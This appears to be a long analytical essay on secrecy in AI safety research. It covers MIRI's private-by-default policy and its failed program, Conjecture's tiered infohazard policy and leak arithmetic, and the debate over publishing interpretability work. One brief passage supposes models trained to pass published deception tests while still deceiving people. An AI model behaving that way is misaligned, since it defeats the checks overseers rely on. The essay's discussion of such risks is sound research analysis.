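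Soares acknowledged that secrecy would matter less if deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was already close to producing AGI. MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of their effect would come from helping people make deep learning systems safe. Many people at MIRI thought this was at least plausible, but they disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive. Soares did not want to commit to a policy that was "safe only in worlds where timelines are short".

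This was a reasonable way to handle the disagreement. Publishing would do little harm if AGI came soon and might do a lot if it came late, so someone unsure about the date has a reason to keep research private. But secrecy helps only if AGI arrives late enough for other people to develop MIRI's ideas, and if those people don't discover the ideas themselves in the meantime.

### How secrecy was supposed to speed up research

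MIRI also thought that secrecy would help its researchers work faster. Soares reported that many of them "flinch away" from an insight if they haven't thought through how it might advance capabilities, and they usually haven't, because that takes a lot of effort. Someone who intends to publish everything can only look for ideas that are safe to make public. Soares feared that this excluded a large share of possible ideas, perhaps including most of the deep ones MIRI needed.

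His evidence was that researchers, including himself, said they could think more freely at retreats or in rooms where everyone understood that the conversation would stay private. The argument also made sense to some people outside MIRI. A reader of Bensinger's post *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) said that people who work on preventing biological attacks have a similar problem. They avoid publicly discussing how to prevent the attacks that worry them, because this might give somebody the idea, and separating what they think about from what they discuss is a real burden.

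Some of the freedom that people felt in closed rooms in 2018 may have come from being on a retreat with a few like-minded colleagues, rather than from privacy. MIRI wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that small research retreats seem to produce unusually good conversations, and presumed that much of this comes from their novelty and fixed length. Its researchers had also found that research felt faster when they lived and worked together in the countryside during the pandemic. MIRI did not report comparing open and closed retreats, which it would have needed to do to separate the effect of privacy from that of the retreat.

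Soares gave two more reasons that had little to do with dangerous ideas. Writing for outsiders takes time, and researchers who expect an audience spend effort making their ideas persuasive and easy to defend. He compared MIRI's approach to that of startups that work in secret before launching a product. He thought this benefit was real but not a major consideration on its own.

Soares also thought outsiders would get little from MIRI's early results. He compared MIRI's work at the time, at best, to the hundreds of pages of laboratory notes in which the physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's intuitions in a few equations that other scientists could use, and Soares saw no harm in making most people wait until MIRI's ideas had reached a similar form. He said that people who had read MIRI's papers often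 badly misunderstood the reasons for the research, which suggested to him that they weren't gaining much from it.

Two of MIRI's reasons for keeping research private concerned spillover, the risk that its work would help someone build more powerful AI. One was that a result might have an application nobody foresaw. The other was that researchers who feared spillover avoided thoughts that seemed dangerous, which slowed their work. MIRI's other reasons would have applied even without this risk: writing less saved time, privacy freed researchers from the pressure of an audience, and early results were hard for outsiders to use.

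Much of MIRI's case for privacy, including its arguments about focus, would apply to any small group doing difficult theoretical work, even one with no dangerous ideas. A safety organization that writes quickly and learns a lot from outside comments cannot use the arguments about focus, so it would have to justify secrecy by the danger of its results alone.

The arguments also conflict a little. If early results are too confused to help outside safety researchers, they are probably too confused to help capabilities researchers, so publishing them would do little harm. MIRI could answer that capabilities researchers might finish developing an idea years later, or that far more people in the field could use an idea for capabilities than for safety. The first answer is plausible, but outside safety researchers might also finish developing an idea if it were published.

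### Keeping the option to publish

MIRI's last argument was that it could always publish later, when it would know more about where an insight led. It could also choose its audience, and Soares mentioned the general public, other closed safety groups, and groups strongly committed to security and the common good.

The value of waiting depends on how likely a result is to be dangerous. Suppose a result has a 90% chance of being harmless and doing 1 unit of good, and a 10% chance of speeding up AI and doing 15 units of harm. Publishing it immediately is worth

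0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6

Now suppose that MIRI waits until it knows whether the result is harmful, publishes only if it is harmless, and loses 30% of the benefit to the delay. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is much better. But if the chance of harm is only 1%, publishing immediately is worth 0.84 and waiting is worth about 0.69. Secrecy by default therefore makes sense when the chance of harm is 10%, but not when it is 1%.

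The example also assumes that MIRI will eventually learn whether publishing would do more good than harm. If MIRI knows no more after several years than it did at the start, publishing still has a negative expected value, and its benefit has shrunk. Waiting for better information would then mean keeping the result secret permanently. Soares recognized part of this problem, writing that the later MIRI releases a result, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely they are to have duplicated the work. MIRI also expected secrecy to make hiring, fundraising and getting outside feedback harder. It considered these drawbacks substantial but accepted them.

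### The policy in use

The clearest exception to the policy involved Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he announced that his own research would stay public by default and that MIRI had agreed this was a reasonable exception. He wanted to collaborate with both safety and machine learning researchers, and he thought that required sharing results. He would still review each result for possible harm, much as his colleagues did, but would try to publish anything he didn't believe posed a meaningful risk.

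Hubinger's subject also made him a good candidate for an exception. He studied how to make sure that a system trained with machine learning pursues the goal its developers intended. In 2018, a reader of Bensinger's post had suggested that someone could consistently support both caution about fundamental insights into intelligence and openness about safety research that doesn't require them. MIRI's treatment of Hubinger fits that distinction, although he didn't give it as the reason.

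In a reply under Hubinger's announcement, a commenter, apparently Soares, wrote that the process was meant to be light. If everyone involved in a research program thought it should obviously be public, it should be made public without "a bunch of bureaucracy". The policy was meant to help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing and to spare them from having to decide too early, not to override what they concluded after reflection. MIRI's *2019 Fundraiser* (2019) presented this as part of a flat management style that respects researchers' judgment.

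In the same reply, the writer expected many people in machine learning to decide that something "seems obviously safe" without enough evidence, because they rarely treat secrecy as a real option and have many social incentives to publish. This is a serious problem for a rule that relies on the people who did the work. Requiring unanimity helps somewhat, because one uneasy colleague is enough to keep a project private. It helps much less when a project has only one or two researchers, or when they all share the same blind spot.

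MIRI continued to publish some work throughout this period. In 2019 it released a paper by Hubinger and four others on how a trained system might develop goals of its own, and a philosophy journal accepted a decision theory paper Soares co-wrote. In its 2020 report, MIRI highlighted two new mathematical frameworks, including Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you have considered. MIRI also said in the report that most of its other research programs were private by default too, and that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

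Infra-Bayesianism is an awkward case for the policy. Kosoy said it opened the way to applying learning theory, the mathematics of how systems learn from data, to many problems that had seemed incompatible with it. A broad new insight into learning sounds much more like probability theory than interval arithmetic. MIRI may have had good reasons to release the work, which was highly abstract, and Kosoy was a research associate who may have had her own views about publishing. But MIRI's report did not describe how anyone weighed the risk, so outsiders can't tell from this case which research MIRI would have kept private.

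### What became of the private research

In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon, and that some thought it might eventually help with every basic alignment problem on their list. He also reported solving the original version of tiling agents, the problem of how an AI system could justify trusting a successor that reasons in the same way. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI's reviews of its public work in 2019 and 2020 don't mention such a paper.

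A year later, he told donors in MIRI's 2019 appeal that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt a little less confused each week. He gave the example of noticing that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed that he had spent so much time on his own confusion, and expected more exciting results soon. MIRI was still growing, and expected to have a research team of 20 by February 2020.

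In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's annual report that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, partly because they thought they were moving too slowly to finish before AGI arrived. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that MIRI was scaling back the program after making less concrete progress than it had expected.

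This failure affected only part of MIRI's research. Its older theoretical work on agents continued, and many staff still had some hope for the theory behind the newer program. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI kept supporting both on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan.

MIRI's later strategy updates do not report releasing the technical details. An employee, speaking personally, discussed the research while answering questions under MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal. The employee described an ambitious push in "2020/2021", involving many people and based on a speculative idea, as the right bet, though it had produced "(essentially) nothing". The dates don't quite match the program that began in 2017, so the employee may have meant its last phase or a later project. The employee said that MIRI had closed its research by default because it feared speeding up progress toward superintelligence.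 In 2018, Soares had also given saving time and helping researchers concentrate as major reasons.

### The turn to policy and the public

In 2018, Soares stressed that MIRI was not doing outreach, because many other people concerned about AI were already trying to influence the field and he thought MIRI was better at research. By January 2024, MIRI had reversed these priorities. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably matter more than research from then on. MIRI's main goal was now an international agreement to stop progress toward AI smarter than humans.

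Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction better than MIRI expected. Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that it should do more technical work to support regulation, such as developing safety standards.

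Bourgon's update also weakens the argument for secrecy, although he didn't discuss the policy. He wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some staff think it more plausible that people could build catastrophic AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a fall 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. This is close to the situation Soares described in 2018, in which existing methods lead to AGI before MIRI's ideas can make much difference to capabilities. If the researchers were right, they had less reason than before to hide a new theory of optimization.

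MIRI's new strategy depends on publicity. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) describes the objective as persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Later that year, a member of the communications team told Roko, an online forum user, that MIRI still did some alignment research, but "much less than before". At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that extinction was extremely likely unless governments intervened.

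The position was similar at the end of 2025, when *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) described technical research as the organization's main focus until about 2022. Since then, Yudkowsky and Soares had written a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI helped to launch and promote, and MIRI had released a draft international agreement to deal with the danger. It planned to expand this work in 2026, with a budget of about $8 million, while supporting "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house. Neither this appeal nor Bourgon's update mentioned nondisclosure by default, so the policy may still apply to the remaining research, which is now a minor part of MIRI's work.

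### Judging results that nobody outside can see

MIRI expected the policy to produce "a significant net speed-up", and its main private program then failed partly because it was too slow. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because theoretical research often fails and nobody ran the same program in the open for comparison. Soares's three possible explanations would also lead to different conclusions about secrecy. Openness would probably have made no difference if the subject was too hard, but an outside critic might have noticed sooner if the theory was wrong.

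It is even harder to tell whether secrecy prevented any spillover. The research failed as a foundation for safe AI, but that doesn't prove it was useless for capabilities. A new optimization method could be just as hard to understand as gradient descent and still solve some problems well. But Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI's algorithms wouldn't be sorting cat pictures anytime soon, and AI companies have since made rapid progress with the deep learning methods that MIRI was trying to replace. Publishing the work would probably have done little to speed up AI.

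Soares said in 2018 that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, which suggests that MIRI worried too much about that paper. This is weak evidence that MIRI also worried too much about the research it kept private, because it released the logical induction paper after deciding it was safe. If its checks worked at all, the papers it published would be less dangerous than the ones it withheld.

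Soares reported slow progress on MIRI's research in 2019 and its failure in 2020, even though this was against the organization's interests. A group that used secrecy to hide poor results would have had reason to keep telling donors that exciting work was under way. The admissions are therefore a good reason to trust MIRI's account of how the research went, but they don't help anyone check its judgment about which results were dangerous.

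MIRI could now provide some of the missing evidence. The earliest results of the 2017 program are about nine years old, and Soares thought it might take five to ten years to see where an insight led. MIRI could publish the results that look harmless in hindsight. It could ask a few trusted outsiders to read the rest and report only whether the work would have helped anyone build more powerful AI.

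## Disclosure levels and internal review

An organization can decide project by project who may know about its research, rather than keeping everything private by default as MIRI did. The fullest public example is the *Internal Infohazard Policy* that Conjecture, a London startup, published in July 2022. The policy assigned every project one of three labels and specified who had to agree before a project could become more open.

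Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, had already seen how hard it is to contain an idea without such rules. He had helped lead EleutherAI, a group that developed open-source language models and did much of its work in public. When Conjecture launched, he explained that its policy should ensure that information was shared deliberately, rather than make publishing as hard as possible. The company assumed that some employees would discover ways to make AI more capable while they worked on alignment.

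### One project from start to release

Suppose a Conjecture researcher on a public interpretability project thinks of experiments that might also reveal a faster way to train networks. Conjecture advised staff in this position to talk privately with the project leader or the "infohazard coordinator", who oversaw all the company's secrets. They could then set up a separate secret project to find out how dangerous the idea was, while the original project stayed public.

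For each new project, the coordinator and the project leader discussed what information it covered, what form that information already took, who knew about it and who should know. They then chose a label:

| Label | Who may know | How to tell someone new | How to make the project more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Ask the project leader, then give every member a chance to object | All members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
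| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organization | Check that the person's group already knows, explain the risks and notify colleagues | All members agree to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve |
| Public | Anyone | Use discretion | Already open |

Any Conjecture employee could ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator needed a good reason to refuse. Staff were also supposed to start any technical or conceptual project in secret if it "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress", but secrecy was not the default for other projects.

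The experiments in the example meet that standard, so the new project is secret. Its leader writes an access document that names everyone who knows about it, including the coordinator, and lists any details they may share more widely. Everyone who knows the secret has to agree to those exceptions. The team moves its files to a restricted folder and discusses the work in person where possible, because written messages leave copies. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* warned staff that Google Docs keeps deleted text in the editing history.

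Conjecture preferred to label a whole project, or all its code, because individual ideas are hard to keep track of. This makes some harmless results secret along with the dangerous ones, but it gives people fewer secrets to remember.

Suppose the researcher meets someone at a conference who has just had a similar idea. The researcher may listen but may not discuss the secret work, even if they are unlikely to meet again. To bring this person into the project, the researcher has to consult the project leader and then tell all the current members. If one of them objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also reject someone the whole team accepts, but is supposed to do so only because of information the team doesn't have.

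If the experiments turn out to be harmless and the team wants to publish them, all members and the coordinator must first agree to make the project private. To make it public, all members must agree again, and a strong majority of the outside reviewers must approve. Conjecture did not define a strong majority. It was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth as reviewers, but was still contacting people when it published the policy.

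Outside reviewers might notice a danger that a whole team had missed, while MIRI's reliance on unanimity could not ensure that anyone would. Yudkowsky and Christiano would have been a useful pair of reviewers because they disagree about spillover. But outside review also means more people know about a result, which is a problem if the reviewers decide that it should stay private.

Conjecture discouraged attempts to make public work secret again, since removing something can draw attention to it. An employee who wanted to do this had to persuade the coordinator, and usually the project leader, that the information was particularly sensitive.

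### The coordinator's powers

Leahy was both chief executive and infohazard coordinator. He had access to every secret and private project, could veto new members of a secret project, and had to approve any change from secret to private. Conjecture wanted staff to have someone to consult about difficult cases. It also thought its chief executive should know everything the company was working on or deliberately avoiding.

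The policy put some limits on Leahy. He could share no more about a secret than the other people who knew it could, and he had to give reasons if he refused to let a project begin in secret. He could decide alone whether someone had leaked information intentionally, but everyone who knew the secret could see how he handled the case. If Leahy came under suspicion, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would take over, possibly with help from the outside reviewers.

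Conjecture's penalty for an intentional leak was immediate dismissal, even for senior leaders. It also asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. It treated mistakes much more leniently and encouraged people to report them quickly. This is sensible, because a company that fires people for accidents will hear about fewer of them, and it can't contain a leak it doesn't know about. But whether an employee kept their job could depend on Leahy's judgment of their intentions.

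Critics of Conjecture argued in 2023 that the policy concentrated too much power in the chief executive. Employees who can't see most of a company's research may not know whether it is making AI more dangerous, so they can't object. This is a serious problem because nothing in the disclosure rules stopped Conjecture from using the findings of its secret projects.

### How likely a secret is to leak

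Conjecture justified small groups with a short calculation. If each of *n* people keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, and one person's behavior has no connection with another's, then the probability that nobody leaks anything is *p*ⁿ. For 30 people, the results are:

- 74% if each person is 99% reliable
- 21% if each person is 95% reliable
- 4% if each person is 90% reliable

Conjecture chose these levels of reliability as illustrations and gave no evidence about how often people leak. It concluded that secrets would get out if everyone in the company knew them.

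Dividing people into small groups limits the damage from leaks more than it prevents them. Suppose the 30 employees work on six secret projects, with five people on each, and each person has a 95% chance of leaking nothing. Each project then has a 77% chance of staying secret. But the chance that nobody leaks anything is still only 21%, because all 30 people still know a secret. On average, 1.4 of the six secrets would get out. If all 30 people knew all six secrets, and anyone who leaked revealed everything, the average would be 4.7.

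The calculation also leaves out time, although Conjecture noted elsewhere in the policy that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping the secret in any given year, the chance that none of the 30 leaks it is 74% after one year and 5% after ten.

The assumption that people behave independently is doubtful for a small company, where employees share an office, managers and many of the same friends. Conjecture warned that stress and isolation make people more likely to reveal secrets, and a crisis could affect everyone at once. If staff are 99% reliable in nine years out of ten, but only 59% reliable in the tenth because of a crisis, their average reliability is still 95%. The chance that nobody leaks in a randomly chosen year is then about 67%, compared with 21% if reliability is 95% every year.

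In the bad year, about 12 of the 30 people would leak, and even a secret that only five people knew would have just a 7% chance of being kept. A company that relies on the simple formula, which assumes that people leak independently, may therefore worry too much about ordinary years and too little about a crisis. Without that assumption, if each person has a 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that all 30 do could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

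The smallest group isn't always the safest. If five people are each 90% likely to keep a secret, there is a 59% chance that all of them will, while for ten people who are each 95% likely, the chance is 60%. If people are more careful when they have colleagues to confide in, a somewhat larger group may be just as secure. Conjecture considered adding a trusted person to some secret projects for emotional support. This person would know the general subject but not the technical details.

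### Objections in 2022

A reader who worked at Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, worried that the coordinator would become a bottleneck. The reader imagined a team asking why a project hadn't finished two months sooner. The answer would be that Leahy had been too busy to approve three collaborators, each of whom sped up the work once they finally joined. The reader suggested deadlines for the coordinator:

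- The same day, and ideally within three hours, for a request to tell someone about a private project.
- Two days for a request to add someone to a secret project.
- Five working days for an initial view on changing a label, with a plan for any approved change under way within two weeks of the request.

The same reader expected outside reviewers to take months over decisions that should take days, and proposed that they agree in advance to answer within a month. The reader also thought Leahy would struggle to plan the company's strategy if nobody else knew all its secrets, and recommended giving one other person full access. This would slightly raise the risk of a leak, but a second person could then notice if Conjecture's secret projects were dangerous in combination.

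Another reader pointed out that the more people knew a secret, the harder it would be to release, because every member had to agree. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a group of three would all agree 73% of the time, but a group of 15 would do so only 21% of the time. A larger group would also be more likely to leak the secret by accident, even though it would be less likely to approve its release.

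This reader wanted the required number of votes to grow more slowly than the group. With a two-thirds rule, the group of 15 would almost always approve. But the majority could ignore the only person who had noticed a danger. A compromise would be to let one person delay a release but require them to explain the danger to the coordinator, who already settled objections to new members this way.

A third objection, from a forum discussion later that year, was that the policy described a process but gave little help in deciding which ideas were dangerous. Conjecture listed five examples of information that staff should presume was infohazardous:

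- Code that trains networks faster.
- A new technique that trains networks faster.
- A new theory that leads to such techniques.
- The fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a published technique for faster training.
- The fact that Conjecture is interested in doing so.

The last two examples are what Bostrom calls attention hazards, since the technique is already public. All five examples are about faster training, but models can improve in other ways. For example, the instruction "let's think step by step" improved models without any training.

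Conjecture's broader test has the opposite problem, since a strict reading would make nearly all interpretability projects secret. Almost any of them could "conceivably" lead to capabilities progress. Conjecture told staff they could openly discuss an idea if it was useful for alignment and had only a low chance of advancing capabilities, but didn't say how low. Before the discovery of induction heads, two reasonable people could have read this guidance and disagreed about whether to keep the work secret.

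The four points for the initial discussion covered what the information was and who had it, but not how much good it would do if other safety researchers could use it. Conjecture knew that sharing was valuable, and wrote that most ideas are useful mainly because they help other people think. But without a step for estimating that value, the coordinator and project leader could easily give more weight to the more obvious danger of sharing.

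### What became of the policy

Conjecture promised to review the policy every quarter. The whole team would meet to discuss what had gone well or badly, and project leaders would check that their access documents were up to date. The company also planned to write better guidelines for choosing labels after a few months' trial. One reader asked for a public update in six months, but acknowledged that it might be hard for Conjecture to give one without revealing something.

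The first quarterly review was due around October 2022. The following month, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported in *Conjecture*, a frank account of the company's first eight months, that the policy bound all employees, but they did not mention a review. There appears to be no public record of whether the reviews took place or what they changed.

A version on the company's website, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), has the same July date but differs in a few places. It keeps the quarterly review and leaves out the plan to write better guidelines. It still requires approval from trusted outsiders before publication but no longer names any candidates, so readers can't tell whether anyone agreed to serve. One passage refers to a list of these people "above", but the list is missing.

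The policy allowed Conjecture to change how it published its safer research. Leahy and colleagues decided that the company had spent too long polishing its work and should share rougher results sooner, but they exempted infohazardous information. A company with one rule for all its research would have found it harder to publish some of it faster without relaxing its precautions for the rest.

Conjecture also hoped that other organizations would adopt similar policies, so that researchers could collaborate without negotiating new terms each time. Leahy and colleagues reported that many people had expressed support, but no other organization had publicly committed to such a policy. They knew of only one organization that had adopted one privately.

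Conjecture then moved toward "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow, and withheld parts of the plan under its infohazard policy. Critics of the company wrote in 2023 that this made the research hard to evaluate, and suggested showing the details to a small group of trusted safety researchers. The private label would have allowed this, but Conjecture had advised staff to use it sparingly because its boundaries were vague.

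These critics also doubted that the policy would last because, as far as they knew, it had no legal force, and Leahy or a majority of the company's owners could cancel it. They pointed out that he had already gone from promoting open-source models at EleutherAI to running one of the most secretive safety organizations. Someone replied that it was unfair to hold this against him, since he had changed his mind in the right direction. That is a fair defense of Leahy, but it doesn't make the policy more binding. The nondisclosure agreements committed employees to secrecy, but the company made no equivalent commitment to keep its rules.

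In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The published policy included an order of succession for the coordinator, but no rule for handling the secrets if the company closed. Former employees still know them, and it is unclear who could now approve their release. An organization that adopts a similar policy should decide this at the start, perhaps by naming an outside body to take over the access documents.

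### Review at other organizations

Anthropic has reportedly used a more flexible approach, weighing the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities. According to a statement that circulated among safety researchers, it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish and uses a formal infohazard review for difficult cases.

This is the net-benefit rule applied to publication. It counts the value of sharing a result as well as the danger, which addresses the main omission in Conjecture's initial assessment. It also avoids making a project secret just because someone can imagine a harmful use. But the rule is as vulnerable to motivated reasoning here as it is when people choose projects.

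A good review procedure could reduce that bias, but the statement doesn't explain who carries out Anthropic's formal review, what makes a case difficult, or whether a reviewer can block publication. Outsiders therefore can't compare Anthropic's safeguards with Conjecture's requirement for unanimous agreement and outside approval. They also can't tell how often Anthropic withholds a result after review for safety reasons rather than to protect its business.

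Even less is known about how other organizations make these decisions. Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute do not appear to have published a comparable step-by-step procedure for safety research that might advance capabilities. Some may well have internal rules. Researchers may also review their work informally, which could be enough for a small team whose members know about one another's projects.

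An organization has little reason to keep its disclosure procedure secret. Conjecture published its labels, voting rules and penalties without identifying any secret projects, and withheld only the section on information security. Readers soon found several flaws without knowing what the rules protected.

Publishing disclosure rules wouldn't show whether an organization follows them. To check, outsiders would need figures such as how many projects it had reviewed, how many it had kept secret and how long each decision took. Conjecture's policy would have made this difficult, because it was meant to hide even the number of secret projects from anyone who didn't need to know. An organization could avoid the problem by letting an outside reviewer inspect its records and report only whether it had followed its procedure.

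## Whether to publish interpretability research

Conjecture and Anthropic review their results in private, but safety researchers argued in public about whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research. The argument began with H3, the state space model whose designers had drawn on Anthropic's induction-heads paper. Chan later recalled that people in AI safety expressed worry about H3 on Twitter, which led to the discussions behind his 2023 proposal with Hobbhahn. The two also asked several researchers for their opinions and published the replies, and many readers added their own.

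### Why understanding a network could help both sides

Hobbhahn and Chan's main worry was that people who understand a system better usually find it easier to improve. Their example was superposition, in which concepts overlap in a model's neurons. Someone looking for signs of deception inside a model first has to separate those concepts. But learning how to do this might also show developers how to store concepts more efficiently, which they thought could perhaps cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten.

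They added that much would depend on the kind of solution. A method for listing the concepts in a finished network would be less useful to developers than a fundamental insight into how transformers work.

A researcher who signed as Lucius thought that safety would require far more understanding than anyone had. His rough standard was that people should be able to write a language model about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. He expected such knowledge to bring massive capability gains, because developers had found existing designs mostly by guesswork and were probably nowhere near the limits of what their hardware and data allowed.

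### Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal

Hobbhahn and Chan wanted researchers to publish most interpretability work. Aligning AI will probably take many people who can build on one another's results, and newcomers cannot see documents that circulate among friends. Publishing also brings criticism, helps unknown researchers get jobs, and attracts academics, who need papers for their careers.

For findings that might do a lot for capabilities, they proposed "differential publishing", in which researchers start with a small audience and widen it only if that seems safe. They described four steps:

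1. Send a private document to a few people who would benefit from it and can keep it confidential.
2. Post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about safety.
3. Release it as a preprint, which academics are much more likely to take seriously than a blog post.
4. Submit it to a major conference, which reaches the widest and most varied audience.

Foundational insights needed the most caution because they can change how people design or train networks. Techniques for detecting whether a network represents something seemed less risky, and another example of a known kind of mechanism seemed very safe. The steps can fail, since a forum post can go viral. Nanda's work on "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule after memorizing examples for a long time, spread widely among academics after he described it on Twitter.

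The proposal assumes that a small audience provides most of the safety benefit. Suppose that publishing a finding widely would do 10 units of good for safety and *h* units of harm by speeding up AI, while sharing it privately would do 80% of the good and 5% of the harm. Publishing is worth 10 − *h* and private sharing is worth 8 − 0.05*h*, so publishing is better only if *h* is below about 2.1. If private sharing did only 30% of the good, publishing would be better if *h* were below about 7.4. Hobbhahn and Chan thought most of the direct benefit came from a fairly small community, and several of their critics disagreed.

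Another argument for secrecy, separate from concerns about capabilities, is that if researchers publish every test for deception, developers might train models to pass those tests. The models could still deceive people in ways nobody had thought to test. Keeping some tests private would give a more accurate picture of how a model will behave.

### The replies

A contributor who signed as Richard favored publishing almost all interpretability research. He considered the risk of advancing capabilities so minor compared with other concerns that he suspected objectors of following a moral rule rather than estimating consequences. If people wanted such rules, he thought they should start with bigger issues, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI companies.

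Nanda also opposed secrecy, but cared more about what the field rewards. He wanted a large field that judges work by how much people learn from it about models, and said he would be sad if making models perform better was the way to gain status. He thought choosing good projects mattered more than deciding afterward what to publish. He considered using interpretability to improve RLHF a hard case. He expected it to improve both capabilities and alignment, but still thought researchers needed to practice it, partly to learn whether such training just makes a model's failures harder to see.

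Casper pointed out that making a network easier to understand often makes it worse at its task. He thought publishing might be especially important in those cases, because a method that lowers performance is unlikely to start a race.

Soares supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. If he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large community whose members shared results freely with one another but not with outsiders, and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. The promise would last until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. He admitted that closing the field would slow its growth. In 2023, he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements before they learned enough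 to prevent a catastrophe, so the field would have to become private at some point along the way. He also said that people who want AI researchers to keep secrets should start with open capabilities research, because it does more harm.

Lucius wanted the field to prepare before it made a dangerous discovery, because afterward it would have the least time to do so. Organizations had few ways to exchange sensitive results, so he suggested vetting and nondisclosure agreements, or at least promises that people would keep as a matter of honor.

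The online post *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* calls for a website where authors could choose who reads each piece. It would not rely on a single list of trusted people, because someone who writes a sensitive post should not automatically be able to read everyone else's. A participant in the 2023 debate suggested a similar system with a legal promise not to use the work for capabilities without the author's permission, but wasn't sure it would work.

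### Do safety and capabilities share one tech tree?

One participant in the debate argued that alignment and capabilities are "all one tech tree", referring to the charts in strategy games that show which inventions a player needs to unlock others. On this view, understanding a network helps people align it about as much as it helps them improve it, and anyone who solves alignment will have worked out most of how to build advanced AI.

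Sorting papers by risk would be pointless if each finding's benefit to safety were exactly proportional to its benefit to capabilities. Suppose a finding produces *s* units of safety progress and speeds up AI by *k* × *s*. In Christiano's formula, the finding's value is *s* × (1 − *k*X), where X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. If *k* is the same for every finding, that value is positive for all of them or for none.

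The few known cases suggest that *k* varies. Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it runs. One commenter called it the only new alignment method to come out of interpretability, and noted that its inventors had been trying to understand models' values. But the capability papers that used interpretability seemed to rely on Anthropic's broad attempt to understand transformers. The commenter concluded that researchers should study values directly and avoid general questions such as superposition.

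Others objected that broad research can reveal problems nobody knew to look for. It has also produced a safety method, a second form of steering inspired by a study of a network trained on the board game Othello. So the commenter's division doesn't hold, and a handful of examples could hardly have established it. The proponent of the single tech tree made the more defensible point that people often learn which side an insight helped most only years after they publish it.

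The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the small number of interpretability researchers. Supporters of publishing said that an extra insight speeds up a small field proportionally more than a large one. Opponents said that capabilities researchers would find most of the uses because there are more of them and their work is easier. One reply was that another way to make progress may hardly help capabilities researchers if they already have many, while a single workable approach could be hugely valuable to a field that has none. That seems right for most findings, but not for those that remove a specific obstacle for capabilities researchers, as the induction-heads work did for state space models.

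### The argument that tools improve through use

Another argument for openness is that if safety depends on reliable software for looking inside models, that software needs thousands of users to report bugs, request features and rewrite the bad parts. Other technologies, such as early cars and the popular programming libraries for neural networks, improved in this way. If safety instead depends on one brilliant insight, a small group could keep it secret without losing much.

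The writer who made this argument accepted that such tools would probably advance capabilities, but preferred a world five years later in which AI was six months further ahead and developers routinely looked inside their models. If all that matters is whether safety research finishes before dangerous AI arrives, the trade is worthwhile when the tools save more than six months of safety work.

A critic replied that people could build an advanced AI from components they understand and still not understand the AI. This limits how much safety the tools provide, but it doesn't address the problems with secrecy. Software that only a few trusted people use will probably be worse at everything, including safety, and a private network keeps the tools from most of the developers whose models need inspecting.

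### What H3 took from interpretability

H3's designers concluded from tests like the induction-head task that a good language model has to remember what followed an earlier token and compare tokens across the text. To do both, H3 computes three signals from each token: a key, a value to remember, and a query to match against other tokens' keys.

When a text contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again later, H3 can recall "Potter". It first shifts the keys by one position, so that the key for "Harry" lines up with the value for "Potter", and multiplies the two. A second component stores the result for the rest of the text. When "Harry" reappears, H3 multiplies the stored result by the new query to retrieve "Potter". Induction heads tag and match tokens in nearly the same two steps.

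The designers then trained small models, each with 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, on 50 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier design | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
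| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

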